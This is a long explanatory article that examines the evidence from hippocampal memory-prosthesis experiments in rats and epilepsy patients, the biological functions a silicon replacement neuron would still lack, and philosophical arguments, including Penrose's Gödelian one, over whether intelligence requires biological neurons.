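Discover's *Augmenting Memory With A Neuroprosthesis* describes the result as a simple algorithm doing the hippocampus's job better than the hippocampus, then asks whether this was possible only because the task was so artificial and repetitive. This seems a reasonable suspicion, because researchers can learn from many examples of successful activity when a monkey does the same task hundreds of times. They would have no examples for something that happens only once, such as the monkey's first sight of a new cage. Remembering single events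 is one of the hippocampus's main jobs.

### The chip and the cells it would replace

Descriptions of the project often don't distinguish the device that the researchers designed from the equipment they used in animals. USC's *Neural prosthesis for hippocampal memory function* describes a system with an electrode array, a chip that runs the MIMO model and a stimulator. It then says that the group has successfully used the prosthesis in rodents, monkeys and people. A reader could easily conclude that the chip had been implanted in the animals.

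The 2012 abstract is worded more carefully, saying that the researchers "outline the design" of a chip with 16 inputs and 16 outputs, which would also amplify the signals and sort the spikes. The rats' electrodes were connected to laboratory equipment. The model ran during the task, and a programmable stimulator delivered the pulses. The experiments therefore tested the model, the stimulation and, in the slice experiment, a much simpler chip, while the complete implant remained a design.

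Another group later built something similar. Ni, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Design of a Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis Chip*, put 16 recording channels, a MIMO processor and an eight-channel stimulator on 3 square millimetres of silicon. They tested the electronics, not the effect on an animal's memory. Their results show that recording introduces errors before the model runs. One electrode often picks up several cells, so the chip has to sort the spikes by their shape. It detected 98.3% of spikes and classified 93.4% correctly. If the second figure refers to the detected spikes, the chip missed or misassigned about one spike in twelve.

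The number of cells is a bigger limitation. Song and colleagues' two models predicted the activity of 19 and 17 CA1 cells from that of 26 and 43 CA3 cells, while a rat's CA1 has several hundred thousand main excitatory cells on each side of the brain. Each model therefore covered fewer than one in ten thousand of them. The rats clearly benefited from a few channels, though, so the device wouldn't need one for every cell to be useful.

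But they benefited because the rest of CA1 was alive. The prosthesis calculates what CA1 cells should do, then relies on those same cells to fire and pass the spikes on to thousands of targets. If CA1 had died, the model could still predict its spikes from CA3, but the electrodes would have to deliver them to the next region, where each missing cell had its own set of connections.

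## The hippocampal prosthesis in patients

The same group has also tested its stimulation in people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had put temporary electrodes into the patients' brains to find out where their seizures began. Some of these electrodes had fine contacts in CA3 and CA1, so the researchers could record single neurons and stimulate the tissue around them while the patients did memory tests. In several experiments the patients recognised more images with stimulation than without it. But the patients' own CA3 and CA1 cells were still firing, so the results are better evidence that stimulation can help a living hippocampus than that a processor can replace part of one.

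### The first trial

The first human results came from Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Eight patients received the stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). The researchers used two tests:

1. In the matching task, the patient saw a simple image, such as a block of colour. The screen went blank for a moment, and the patient then had to find the image among four or five.
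2. In the recognition test, the patient first did the matching task with distinctive photographs. Up to 75 minutes later, the patient saw sets of three pictures and had to pick out the photographs from before.

The researchers first recorded each patient's spikes during the matching task and fitted a MIMO model to them. In a later session, they stimulated CA1 with patterns derived from the model while the patient looked at the image to be remembered. Scores improved by 37% on the matching task and 35% on the recognition test.

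Both figures are relative changes. A patient who recognised 60 of 100 photographs without stimulation and 81 with it would have improved by 35%, although the score rose by only 21 percentage points.

### Turning a decoder into a stimulator

For later experiments the group built a second model, the memory decoding model (MDM). Unlike the MIMO model, it links spikes in both CA3 and CA1 to the category of the image (animal, building, plant, tool or vehicle).

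The basic calculation gives every neuron a weight for each stretch of time around the moment when the patient touches the image. For the category "animal", the model adds up the weights of the spikes that occurred, along with a constant, and turns the total s into a probability:

probability of "animal" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the constant is −1.4, the probability with no informative spikes is 20%, which is right for one category in five. A spike from neuron A in a certain tenth of a second, with a weight of 1.2, raises the probability to 45%. If neuron B then fires at a moment when its weight is −0.8, the probability drops to 27%. The full model combines many such calculations, some with coarse time steps and some with fine ones.

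*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned this into stimulation. For each patient, they derived a pattern for each image category from the activity recorded during all the trials in that category, then removed whatever the categories had in common. The result was a fixed four-second schedule of pulses for each category, on up to 16 channels. A script that already contained the category of each image selected which schedule to play.

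The stimulator therefore uses five stored patterns and doesn't calculate CA1's response to any input. Outside the laboratory, it would need another source of information about what the patient was looking at.

Separately, there is fairly good evidence that the hippocampus has distinct patterns for these categories. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (She, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 24 patients, with an average of 30 neurons per patient. The decoder's score is a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. When patients touched the image they had to remember, the average scores for the five categories ranged from 0.29 to 0.47.

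For example, if 20 of 100 images show animals, a decoder that labels 20 images as animals and gets 10 of them right scores 0.375. Picking 20 images at random would get about four right. When She and colleagues shuffled the labels, or used spikes from before the image appeared, the score fell to about zero.

Decoding depended on the timing of the spikes. A decoder that only counted each neuron's spikes over two seconds did no better than chance. Randomly shifting every spike by up to 20 milliseconds also brought the full decoder close to chance. The second result is a little puzzling, because decoders that counted spikes in 100-millisecond bins still did better than chance, and such small shifts would leave about 90% of spikes in the same bin. So it is uncertain how precisely a stimulator would need to time its pulses.

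CA3 and CA1 shared some of the category information, but 46% of what the decoder used came from CA1 alone. This is a problem for a model that has to predict CA1 activity from a few dozen CA3 cells. The information missing from the CA3 recordings might have been in cells that the electrodes didn't reach, or it might have come from the entorhinal cortex.

She and her colleagues also warn that a good decoder is not necessarily a good stimulator. A decoder can identify the right category without information about which neuron fired, but stimulation usually has to reach particular cells. The 2024 study used 150-microamp pulses, stronger than those in the rat experiments, and the researchers calculated them for each channel rather than each neuron.

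The models were also fitted to trials with almost no failures to compare with the successes. Patients in the decoding study got 99% of the matching trials right, and those in the 2024 study typically made two mistakes or fewer in 150 trials. A model fitted to these trials can learn which spikes go with looking at a tool, but not which spikes go with a tool that the patient will still recognise an hour later.

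### Patients with brain injuries

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of model in a larger group of 25 patients, from the same pool as the 2018 study. Seven had epilepsy that began with a serious head injury, seven had a history of milder knocks to the head, and eleven had neither. The experimenters did not learn which group each patient was in until they had scored the results.

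About a third of the matching trials had no stimulation, another third used a stimulation pattern from the model, and the rest used a control pattern. The control pattern was random in the MIMO sessions and belonged to the wrong category in the MDM sessions. At least 15 minutes later, the patients rated images for familiarity from 0 to 5, without stimulation.

A trial counted as correct if the patient rated the remembered image at least 3 and no lower than another image from the same trial, and did not rate a completely new image 5. A patient who rated every image 4 would therefore score 100%, which makes the percentages hard to compare with those from other memory tests. The scoring rule doesn't explain a difference between stimulated and unstimulated trials, because the patients rated images from both in the same session, in random order.

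| Stimulation | Head injury | Patients | Model's pattern | No stimulation | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO | none | 4 | 89.7% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| MIMO | repeated or milder | 2 | 65.9% | 52.3% | 12.5% |
| MIMO | serious | 5 | 80.8% | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| MDM | none | 10 | 79.9% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| MDM | repeated or milder | 5 | 79.1% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| MDM | serious | 4 | 78.6% | 61.8% | 58.5% |
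| Both combined | none | 11 | 81.1% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Both combined | repeated or milder | 7 | 75.4% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Both combined | serious | 7 | 80.5% | 70.6% | 60.2% |

In the combined figures, stimulation produced a gain of about ten percentage points in every group, or 14 to 16% in relative terms. These figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that stimulation helped patients with brain injuries more than the others, and the paper's own summary describes the benefit for controls and patients with serious injuries as equal. The main statistical analysis should have found an interaction between injury and stimulation if injury had changed the effect, but it found none.

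MIMO stimulation seemed to work best in patients without a head injury and MDM stimulation in those with a serious one, but some of these groups are so small that one or two people could determine the result. Of the five patients with serious injuries who received MIMO stimulation, the two with impaired memory improved from 55.8% to 75.1%, while the three with normal memory barely changed, from 85.5% to 84.7%.

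Impaired memory may be the more important factor. Across all the MIMO sessions, patients whose memory was impaired before surgery improved from 54.9% to 73.1%, while those with normal memory improved from 77.1% to 88.2%. The impaired group had more room to improve, and their lower starting score makes any gain look larger as a percentage, but they also gained more in points (18.2 versus 11.1). An analysis of the percentage changes found a significant effect of memory status. The 2018 study, which had fewer patients, had suggested that memory status made little difference.

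There are several reasons to be cautious about the data. The researchers left out trials with buildings after seeing the results, because MDM stimulation had always lowered scores on them. This makes the MDM look better than it was. They argued that the category was too mixed, since it ranged from houses to bridges. The patient table also lists 13 people tested with MIMO stimulation and 15 with MDM stimulation, but the reported results are for 11 and 19.

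Two of the MDM rows have identical scores without stimulation and with the control pattern. This is probably not a copying error, because the paper also divides these groups by memory status, and averaging the subgroups gives nearly the same figures for both rows.

### Patterns for animals, plants and tools

A pattern that represents tools should help a patient remember a tool but not a plant. Roeder and colleagues tested this in 2024 with fixed MDM patterns in 14 patients. Twelve of them were also in the 2022 study, so this was largely a closer look at the same people.

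The researchers compared stimulated and unstimulated trials for each patient and each category, which gave 67 usable patient-category pairs. Stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved recognition in nine pairs and significantly worsened it in five. These 14 pairs are 20.9% of the total, although the abstract gives 22.4%. With all categories combined, three patients did significantly better with stimulation and four did significantly worse.

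The results were more encouraging in the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. In this subgroup, 37.9% of the pairs changed significantly, with nine gains and two losses. But two of the six patients accounted for six of the nine gains. The classification of patients is also somewhat uncertain, since the 2022 paper lists one patient as having normal memory and the 2024 paper lists the same patient as mildly impaired.

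Each comparison typically used only six or seven trials with the matching pattern and ten or eleven without stimulation. With seven trials, a single answer changes the score by 14 percentage points. Roeder and colleagues estimate that the statistical power was about 10%, so a real effect of the size they assumed would reach significance only about one time in ten. When power is this low, effects that reach significance also tend to look larger than they are.

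The most informative comparison is between the matching patterns and the wrong ones, such as the building pattern used with a picture of a plant. The matching patterns produced nine gains and five losses, while the wrong patterns produced seven gains and nine losses. The difference is in the expected direction, but if matching had no effect, a split at least this favourable would still occur about one time in five, assuming the pairs are independent.

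Roeder told Physics World that the study showed it is possible to stimulate for specific information. The numbers don't seem strong enough to support that claim. The researchers are more careful in the paper, where they accept that the patterns were less specific to their categories than intended. For example, a pattern for "plant" may partly be a pattern for green things, and help with any picture that contains a lot of green.

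### Stimulating only when memory is failing

Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania took another approach, which doesn't try to reproduce a memory's code. It grew out of a disappointing result. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, Jacobs, Miller and colleagues (2016) gave patients 50 electrical pulses a second while they learned words or locations. Stimulating the hippocampus worsened their memory by an average of 8%, and stimulating the entorhinal cortex worsened it by 9%, according to Neuroscience News' *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory*. None of the 49 patients improved significantly.

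One possible reason is that the stimulation disrupted activity that was already working well. *Direct brain stimulation modulates encoding states and memory performance in humans* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2017) predicted that the same disruption would help when the brain was in a poor state for learning. In an article by Jake Remaly for the medical news site MDedge, Kahana said the group would next train a program on each patient's brain activity and stimulate only when the program predicted that memory was about to fail.

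Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues tried this while patients learned lists of words (*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, 2018). The predictions were only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A fair test of this method has to compare words learned in similar brain states. Suppose a patient normally recalls 50% of the words learned at good moments and 30% of those learned at bad ones. If stimulation at bad moments raises recall to 36%, that is still below the patient's overall average. Ezzyat and colleagues therefore ran the classifier on some lists without stimulating, so they could compare stimulated words with unstimulated words learned in an equally poor state.

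Roeder and colleagues report that earlier stimulation of the temporal lobe improved recall by 12 to 25%, and that the version triggered by brain states improved it by up to 100% in some patients. Their summary of other groups' results may be inexact, because they give the impairment in Jacobs and colleagues' study as 20 to 50%, far above the reported averages. The percentages also come from tests as different as recalling a list of about 12 words within ten minutes and recognising a picture an hour later.

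Ezzyat and colleagues' stimulator did not have to calculate a signal that any neuron would have sent, or represent the word on the screen. If a device can improve memory just by interrupting a bad state, then better memory in patients with the hippocampal prosthesis is not enough to show that the prosthesis has taken over a computation.

### Has the device replaced anything?

Hampson described the 2018 stimulation as working "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it," according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center. A hippocampal prosthesis is usually defined more ambitiously. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines it as a closed-loop system that bypasses damaged parts of the hippocampus. In the human studies, CA3's own connections to CA1 remained in place, so the stimulation added to whatever signals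 they were already carrying.

Many of the patients in the 2024 study had an unhealthy hippocampus. Seizures began there, on one or both sides, in eight of the 14. But the patient who improved in the most categories, four of five, had seizures that started outside the temporal lobe. That improvement is hard to explain as the device bypassing damaged tissue.

The MIMO sessions come closest to replacement if a processor calculated each pattern from CA3's spikes as they occurred. The group's descriptions of this are inconsistent. According to Wake Forest's account of the first trial, the researchers derived a code from correct responses and played it back. Roeder and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a script "preprogrammed to emulate" the models controlled the stimulation. In 2024 they wrote that the MIMO model had worked in real time, so they had needed to find the same neurons again on the day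 of stimulation. That need favours a live calculation, because a stored pattern doesn't require spikes as input.

A live calculation would show that a conventional processor can keep up with a few dozen human neurons, which was already likely because the MIMO model needs only modest arithmetic. It would not show that the calculation caused the improvement unless live patterns also worked better than good stored ones. The 2022 study came closest to testing this by comparing MIMO stimulation with the fixed MDM patterns, and its main analysis found no significant difference between the two models. However, the MDM patterns were also sparser and designed for categories, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of using fixed patterns.

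The results with random patterns rule out the explanation that any current in CA1 helps. In the 2024 study, all five patients who received random stimulation did significantly worse with it than with none. A low pulse rate can't be sufficient by itself either, because the random patterns had the same limit of 20 pulses a second on a channel as the model's patterns. Roeder and colleagues had suggested that their stimulation might work partly because of this limit, which is far below the 50 pulses a second that impaired memory in Jacobs and colleagues' study. Since random stimulation can do harm, the benefit of the model's patterns should be measured against no stimulation. Comparing them with random patterns makes the benefit look larger.

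The random patterns can't show that the stimulation carried information about a particular image. As with the patterns sent from one rat to another, a MIMO pattern might help CA1 store whatever the patient is looking at. The researchers could test this by delivering the pattern calculated for one picture while the patient looks at another.

The MIMO model would also be harder to train for a patient who really needed a replacement than for these patients, because it has to learn from recordings in which CA3 successfully drives CA1. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if memory is badly damaged before anyone can record normal activity. If CA3 itself had died, the device would need to record from an earlier stage, as the chip in the slice experiment did.

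All the human results for MIMO and MDM stimulation described here come from the same Wake Forest and USC collaboration, and many of the patients took part in more than one study. Kahana's group is independent, but it tested a different method. Mo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it "remains to be established" whether the first trial's improvement holds in larger groups, in other parts of the brain and on other tasks. For a useful replication, another team would need to recruit new patients and set the categories, subgroups and scoring rule before testing began.

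## What a replacement that only copies spikes leaves out

The hippocampal prosthesis could leave everything but spikes to the living cells around its electrodes. A device that took over from dead cells would have to do the rest of their work too. *Information and Communication Theoretical Understanding and Treatment of Spinal Cord Injuries* (2020) lists plasticity (the ability to change with use) and lifelong compatibility with living tissue among the requirements for an artificial neuron. It concludes that no working prototype at the time was a complete replacement for a biological neuron. None of the devices described so far is a complete replacement either.

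Neurons also pass current directly to their neighbours, release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses, and exchange substances with the blood and the brain's other cells. A processor could calculate many of these effects, but detecting and producing them where a device meets living cells is much harder.

### Connections that change

Synapses strengthen and weaken over periods from seconds to a lifetime. The stronger CA1 responses in the stimulated rats were probably an example of this. Godfrey-Smith (2016) argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that even the differences between a neuron's responses to a repeated stimulus aren't mere noise, because the brain can use them as a basis for useful changes.

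Inside a processor, a synapse's strength is a number, but the strength of a synapse between a chip and a living cell depends on both sides. If a chip replaces the sending cell, the living cell can still add or remove receptors, while the chip has to adjust how much transmitter it releases. Synapses also form and vanish. A chip can add an internal connection by adding an entry to a table, but a new connection to a living cell requires another electrode or a living fibre that grows towards the chip.

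Some synaptic output doesn't depend on the axon. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that local spikes in a dendrite can release transmitter there while rarely affecting the cell body or the axon. A device that perfectly copied the axon's spikes would miss this output.

### Chemicals that spread

Neuromodulators such as dopamine reach many cells at once and change how those cells respond to their other inputs. They generally act more slowly and for longer than ordinary transmitters, because their receptors start chains of reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. A replacement for the fly's Usnea cells might be useless for feeding if it sent all their spikes but released no neuropeptides, which also act slowly.

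It is easy to add a neuromodulator to a program. In a simple learning rule,

change in strength = 0.1 × coincidence × dopamine

where "coincidence" is 1 if an input arrived just before the cell fired and 0 otherwise. If the dopamine level is 0.5, the synapse gains 0.05, and if it is zero, the synapse stays as it was. This costs one extra multiplication, but a chip among living cells needs a chemical sensor to find out the dopamine level. If it replaces a cell that releases dopamine, it also needs a supply. A neuron makes its own, whereas a chip would need a store that somebody refills.

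Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so it can spread well beyond any synapse. Neurons, blood vessels and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) exchange it, Godfrey-Smith writes, and it affects both plasticity and the distribution of receptors. These changes can outlast the gas. A diffusing molecule typically takes four times as long to travel twice as far. How much gas reaches a cell therefore depends on where the nearby sources are and when each was active, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. A device would need a sensor to detect the gas and a chemical source to produce it.

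### Electrical junctions and fields

Some neurons connect through gap junctions, tiny channels that join the inside of one cell to the inside of another. The current through them is

current = conductance × (neighbour's voltage − own voltage)

If the neighbour is at −50 millivolts, the cell is at −70 millivolts and the conductance between them is 1 nanosiemens, a current of 0.02 nanoamps flows into the cell. There is almost no delay because no transmitter is involved. Pinto and colleagues linked their electronic neurons in this way.

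Gap junctions are probably the easiest of these mechanisms to imitate, because a dynamic clamp can measure the voltage and inject the right current. But many types of molecule also pass through gap junctions, as the philosopher Ned Block notes in a passage quoted in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023), and an electrode can't transfer those molecules.

Neurons can also affect one another through the electric fields their currents create in the surrounding fluid. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, write that neuroscientists traditionally didn't attribute a function to these fields but increasingly do. The paper describes a study in which neurons processing visual information fired in step when an animal attended to a stimulus and out of step when it didn't.

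In a 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith described a similar effect in flies that were shown a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object. After researchers linked the smaller object with activity in a reward circuit, the flies were more likely to attend to it, and oscillations in their brains locked on to its flicker. Oscillations of this type repeat 20 to 30 times a second, so each cycle lasts 33 to 50 milliseconds.

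Both experiments show that synchronised activity accompanies attention, but they don't show that the field causes the synchrony, since ordinary synapses could cause it. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, argues that the field's near-instantaneous effects help to make an equivalent device impossible. But a living cell's voltage takes time to follow changes in the field. The earlier example neuron had a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so a dynamic clamp that updates every 25 microseconds could recalculate its current 800 times while the cell was still responding.

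An electrode can sense the local electric field, but reproducing the field's shape is harder. A neuron's currents flow in and out of the cell along its whole dendritic tree, so a chip that only delivered pulses to the cell's targets would create a very different field.

### Glia, blood and energy

Glial cells keep neurons alive and also influence their activity. Cao cites experiments in which transmitter from glial cells synchronised neurons in slices of hippocampus, and others in which astrocytes, one type of glial cell, directly controlled the startle responses of fruit flies. Glia can therefore affect behaviour within the time a single movement takes. They also release a growth factor that helps keep neurons' activity within its normal range, which is a slower process.

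Replacing a neuron's neighbours could change the neuron itself. Cao notes that neurons grown in a dish carry unusual combinations of receptors because they encounter different growth factors. A living cell surrounded by chips might change in a similar way, even if the chips sent it all the right spikes. She also warns that neurons in slices often oscillate in ways they rarely do in the intact brain. The chip that replaced CA3 was tested in a slice, which is a further reason for caution about it.

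Active neurons also increase local blood flow for several seconds. Christopher Moore and Cao have proposed that blood flow in turn influences how neurons process information. ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, also carries signals between cells.

A chip runs on electricity, so its activity wouldn't automatically draw in more blood or release ATP. It could measure blood flow with a suitable sensor, but it would have to release chemicals to change the flow.

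### Why Cao doubts that silicon could do it

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups could have the same psychological states. Cao agrees that what matters is what the parts of a brain do, but argues that this restricts what they can be made of. For example, a brain's colour has no function, but probably no one could build a working duplicate entirely from green materials.

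Cao argues that a part's function includes the changes it makes to itself, because these alter how it will respond later. As Campero and colleagues summarise her argument, a replacement neuron would need to respond to many chemicals, in ways that depend on where they reach its surface and on its history. It would also have to keep changing how it fires and how it releases transmitter. Evolution built these abilities out of the same processes that keep the cell alive, so an engineer can't copy the signalling and leave out the rest. A part that did all this would have to be so like a neuron that a silicon chip would not be a realistic candidate.

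Cao intends this as a claim about the laws of nature, not just about present technology, but it applies only to the brain as a whole in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about replacing specific abilities under restricted conditions, so a working cochlear implant or a restored lobster rhythm doesn't refute her claim. She also leaves open whether a true functional duplicate would be conscious.

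Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion from metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell maintains itself. At the scale of nanometres, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, and its parts change slightly with use. Engineers design computers so that ordinary use changes the hardware as little as possible. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer can really perceive or learn in a broad sense, but thinks it can't share the fine details of how a living brain does these things.

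Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that this argument fails largely because metabolism is modular. If signalling is separate enough from the cell's other processes, a device might copy signalling alone. *Minds, machines, and molecules* instead accepts Godfrey-Smith's criteria and argues that some existing molecular machines meet them. That would widen the choice of materials, but it wouldn't help the case for conventional processors.

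### Adding what is missing

An engineer could add all these mechanisms to the model. In a comment on Parra's post, Mitchell Porter argued that they don't threaten the computational theory of mind, because they only require a simulation with a little more detail. Parra replied that "a little more" understated how much detail would be needed.

The amount of computation a replacement needs depends on how much detail it models. A program that tracked ten chemical quantities at each of the whisker cell's 8,000 synapses and updated them every millisecond would make 80 million updates a second, which one processor core could probably manage. But Cao points out that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. If a replacement had to model every molecule, it could be impossible to build even though the calculation is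 possible in principle.

Parra accepts that a simulation of a flowing liquid can leave out the atoms, but says such a simulation works only under the conditions it was designed for. The same is probably true of simulated neurons, and experiments can show which details a model must include. Shiu and colleagues' fly model left out neuropeptides and still did well on most cell types. Its failure with Usnea is a good reason to add neuropeptides, but it doesn't justify simulating every water molecule.

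### How close is close enough?

No replacement will match a neuron exactly. Godfrey-Smith argues in his talk that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense, because one can always ask about another millisecond or a few more ions. He also describes the philosopher David Chalmers's reply that, because biological systems are noisy, a substitute only has to produce an output that the original might have produced.

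However, a test of the replacement has to check many outputs together as well as one at a time. Suppose a living cell responds after 1 millisecond on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds. If a device always takes 1.5 milliseconds, each of its responses is within the cell's normal range. But the cell's average over 100 independent responses would have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 milliseconds, so the device's average is ten standard deviations too late. Synapses that change according to the timing of spikes could respond to this consistent delay. The problem is a reason to make the test stricter rather than to give up on a replacement, because an engineer could correct the average delay and add some random variation.

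Godfrey-Smith replies to Chalmers that neurons constantly change as they work, so small differences between a neuron and its replacement would accumulate. They probably would, but two possible histories of the same living cell would also drift apart, especially if the cell is chaotic, like the isolated lobster cells. Drift makes a device a poor replacement only if the device changes in ways the living cell could not have.

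The brain can also cope without any particular cell. Campero and colleagues describe work from Earl Miller's laboratory that found that the exact neurons maintaining a memory vary from trial to trial. A brain that tolerates this could probably tolerate a mediocre chip, or even one that does nothing, so the success of a single replacement would be weak evidence that the chip does the neuron's work.

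The test becomes harder when there are many chips. Suppose a living cell adds up 100 equally strong inputs from chips. If each input has an independent random error of about 10%, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by 1%. But if every input is 10% too weak, the total is also 10% too weak, and a million chips of the same design might well share such a fault.

### Counting the borders

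A chip needs real chemicals only where it meets living tissue. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a first chip with tiny devices that convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once a neighbouring neuron is also a chip, the two can connect digitally, without the converters between them. A program that simulates a whole region still has to calculate any effects dopamine or nitric oxide would have had there, but it doesn't need the substances themselves.

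Replacing neighboring cells together can greatly reduce the number of interfaces with living cells. A chip that replaces the whisker cell alone has 8,000 incoming synapses and 3,000 target cells, so it needs 11,000 interfaces. If chips replace a region of a million such cells, and 90% of the connections stay inside the region, each chip needs only 1,100 interfaces, or 1.1 billion in total. A million chips scattered thinly through living tissue would need 11 billion.

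The device can do better still with incoming signals by reading spikes from the axons before they reach their synapses. The 1.1 billion connections include 800 million incoming synapses. If each axon from outside makes 1,000 synapses in the region, these come from 800,000 axons. The device could read each axon once and distribute its spikes internally. It could also estimate the dopamine level without a chemical sensor, from the spikes of the axons that release dopamine. It would still need sensors for hormones in the blood, but a few might be enough for the whole region, since the same blood reaches all of it.

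The outgoing signals are more difficult. If the region's own axons survive, the device might stimulate them electrically, as a cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve. But an axon cut off from its cell body normally dies, and the device would then need to reach 300 million targets and give each the right chemical signal. Even the 800,000 inputs far outnumber the 32 wires in each rat with the hippocampal prosthesis.

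For signals that travel only a short way, such as gases and currents through gap junctions, the border is the region's surface. About 6% of the cells in a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 cells are in the outermost layer, compared with 0.6% in a cube with 1,000 cells along each side. If a gas reaches five cells deep, the shares of cells within its reach are 27% and 3%. A larger region therefore has a smaller share of its cells at the border, although the number of border cells keeps growing until there is little living brain left to connect to.

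The order of replacement also matters. If chips replace a fraction *p* of the cells at random, the share of all connections that join a chip to a living cell is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If neurons are replaced at random, the share of connections that join a chip to a living cell is about 2% when 1% of the cells are chips, rises to 50% when half are, and falls back to 2% at 99%, so replacement is hardest at the halfway point. Replacing one compact region after another avoids most of that rise, and once the whole brain is electronic, its only borders are with the nerves, the blood and the rest of the body. None of this helps the first chip, because every cell it connects to is alive.

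## What replacement would show about intelligence

Suppose that engineers solved the problems at the borders and replaced every neuron in a person's brain with a processor. If the person still held conversations, learned new skills and solved problems as well as before, it would be hard to deny that a brain without neurons can be intelligent. None of the devices described so far has fully taken over from even one neuron in a mammal's brain, so for now the case rests on an argument:

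1. A neuron affects behaviour only through its effects on other cells.
2. Processors can reproduce those effects closely enough.
3. So a person with processors in place of neurons would behave as before.
4. Intelligence is a capacity that shows in behaviour.
5. So intelligence doesn't require biological neurons.

### How far the evidence goes

The claim that neurons affect behaviour only through other cells is fairly safe. A neuron in the cortex can't move a hand by itself, so its activity has to reach the muscles through other cells. The claim does require counting released chemicals and electric fields, as well as spikes, among a neuron's effects on other cells.

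A single neuron can have large effects. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that spikes induced in one neuron of an awake mouse quickly activated widespread responses in the surrounding cortex. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments by Houweling and Brecht showing that rodents can detect the stimulation of one cortical cell. A brain may cope well with a chip that stays silent, but it could notice one that fires a burst at the wrong moment.

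The claim that processors can reproduce these effects has much less support, and Cao's doubts about silicon concern this claim. A computed neuron slowed the rhythm of living lobster cells in real time, an encoder produced nearly normal spikes in the retinas of blind mice, and a chip replaced CA3 in a slice of hippocampus. Each device performed only some of a neuron's functions, and only for a short time. The argument requires chips that can each send signals to thousands of targets, handle slow chemical signals and keep learning for decades, in a brain of 86 billion cells.

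Some philosophers would object that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and argued that it would have no intelligence at all. This is a good objection to judging an unknown machine by its conversation alone, but it has little force against a copied brain, which would produce its replies through the same organisation as the original. (Whether the person would still have experiences is a separate question.)

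### Penrose's objection

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose thinks that no processor, however fast, could do what a conscious brain does. A physical process can follow exact mathematical laws and still be impossible to compute. Penrose (1990) suspects that such a process occurs where quantum physics gives way to the physics of larger objects, and that brains use it in conscious thought. If so, a program couldn't properly simulate even the outward behaviour of a conscious person.

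His main evidence comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could generate everything they prove. In outline, Penrose argues as follows:

1. Take any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that F can't prove, but that is true if F is consistent.
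3. A mathematician who trusts F can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician therefore knows something that F can't prove. Since this works for any F that mathematicians could trust, no program captures their understanding.

Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* traces the standard reply to Putnam in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows the mathematician only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Consistency is easy to establish for simple textbook systems, but a system that captured human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that if our reasoning did come from a sound system (one that proves only truths), we should expect to be unable to tell that it was sound.

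The ability to recognise any consistent system would be astonishing, because it would settle problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have tried to settle it since 1742. Suppose somebody adds the conjecture as an axiom to a simple system of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and ordinary arithmetic within the system can verify this, so the system contradicts itself. If the conjecture is true, the system is consistent. Anyone who could see whether this system is consistent would therefore know whether the conjecture is true.

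Penrose also has a subtler argument, in which a mathematician supposes that F captures her own reasoning. Because she trusts her reasoning, she concludes that F combined with this supposition is sound, and that the combined system's Gödel statement must be true. The combined system can't prove that statement, so she has reached a conclusion that F, which was meant to capture her reasoning, can't. Chalmers found this harder to answer, and eventually attributed the problem to her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. He showed that, under plausible assumptions, such certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction goes away if the reasoner restricts her claims to statements that a particular computation will never stop.

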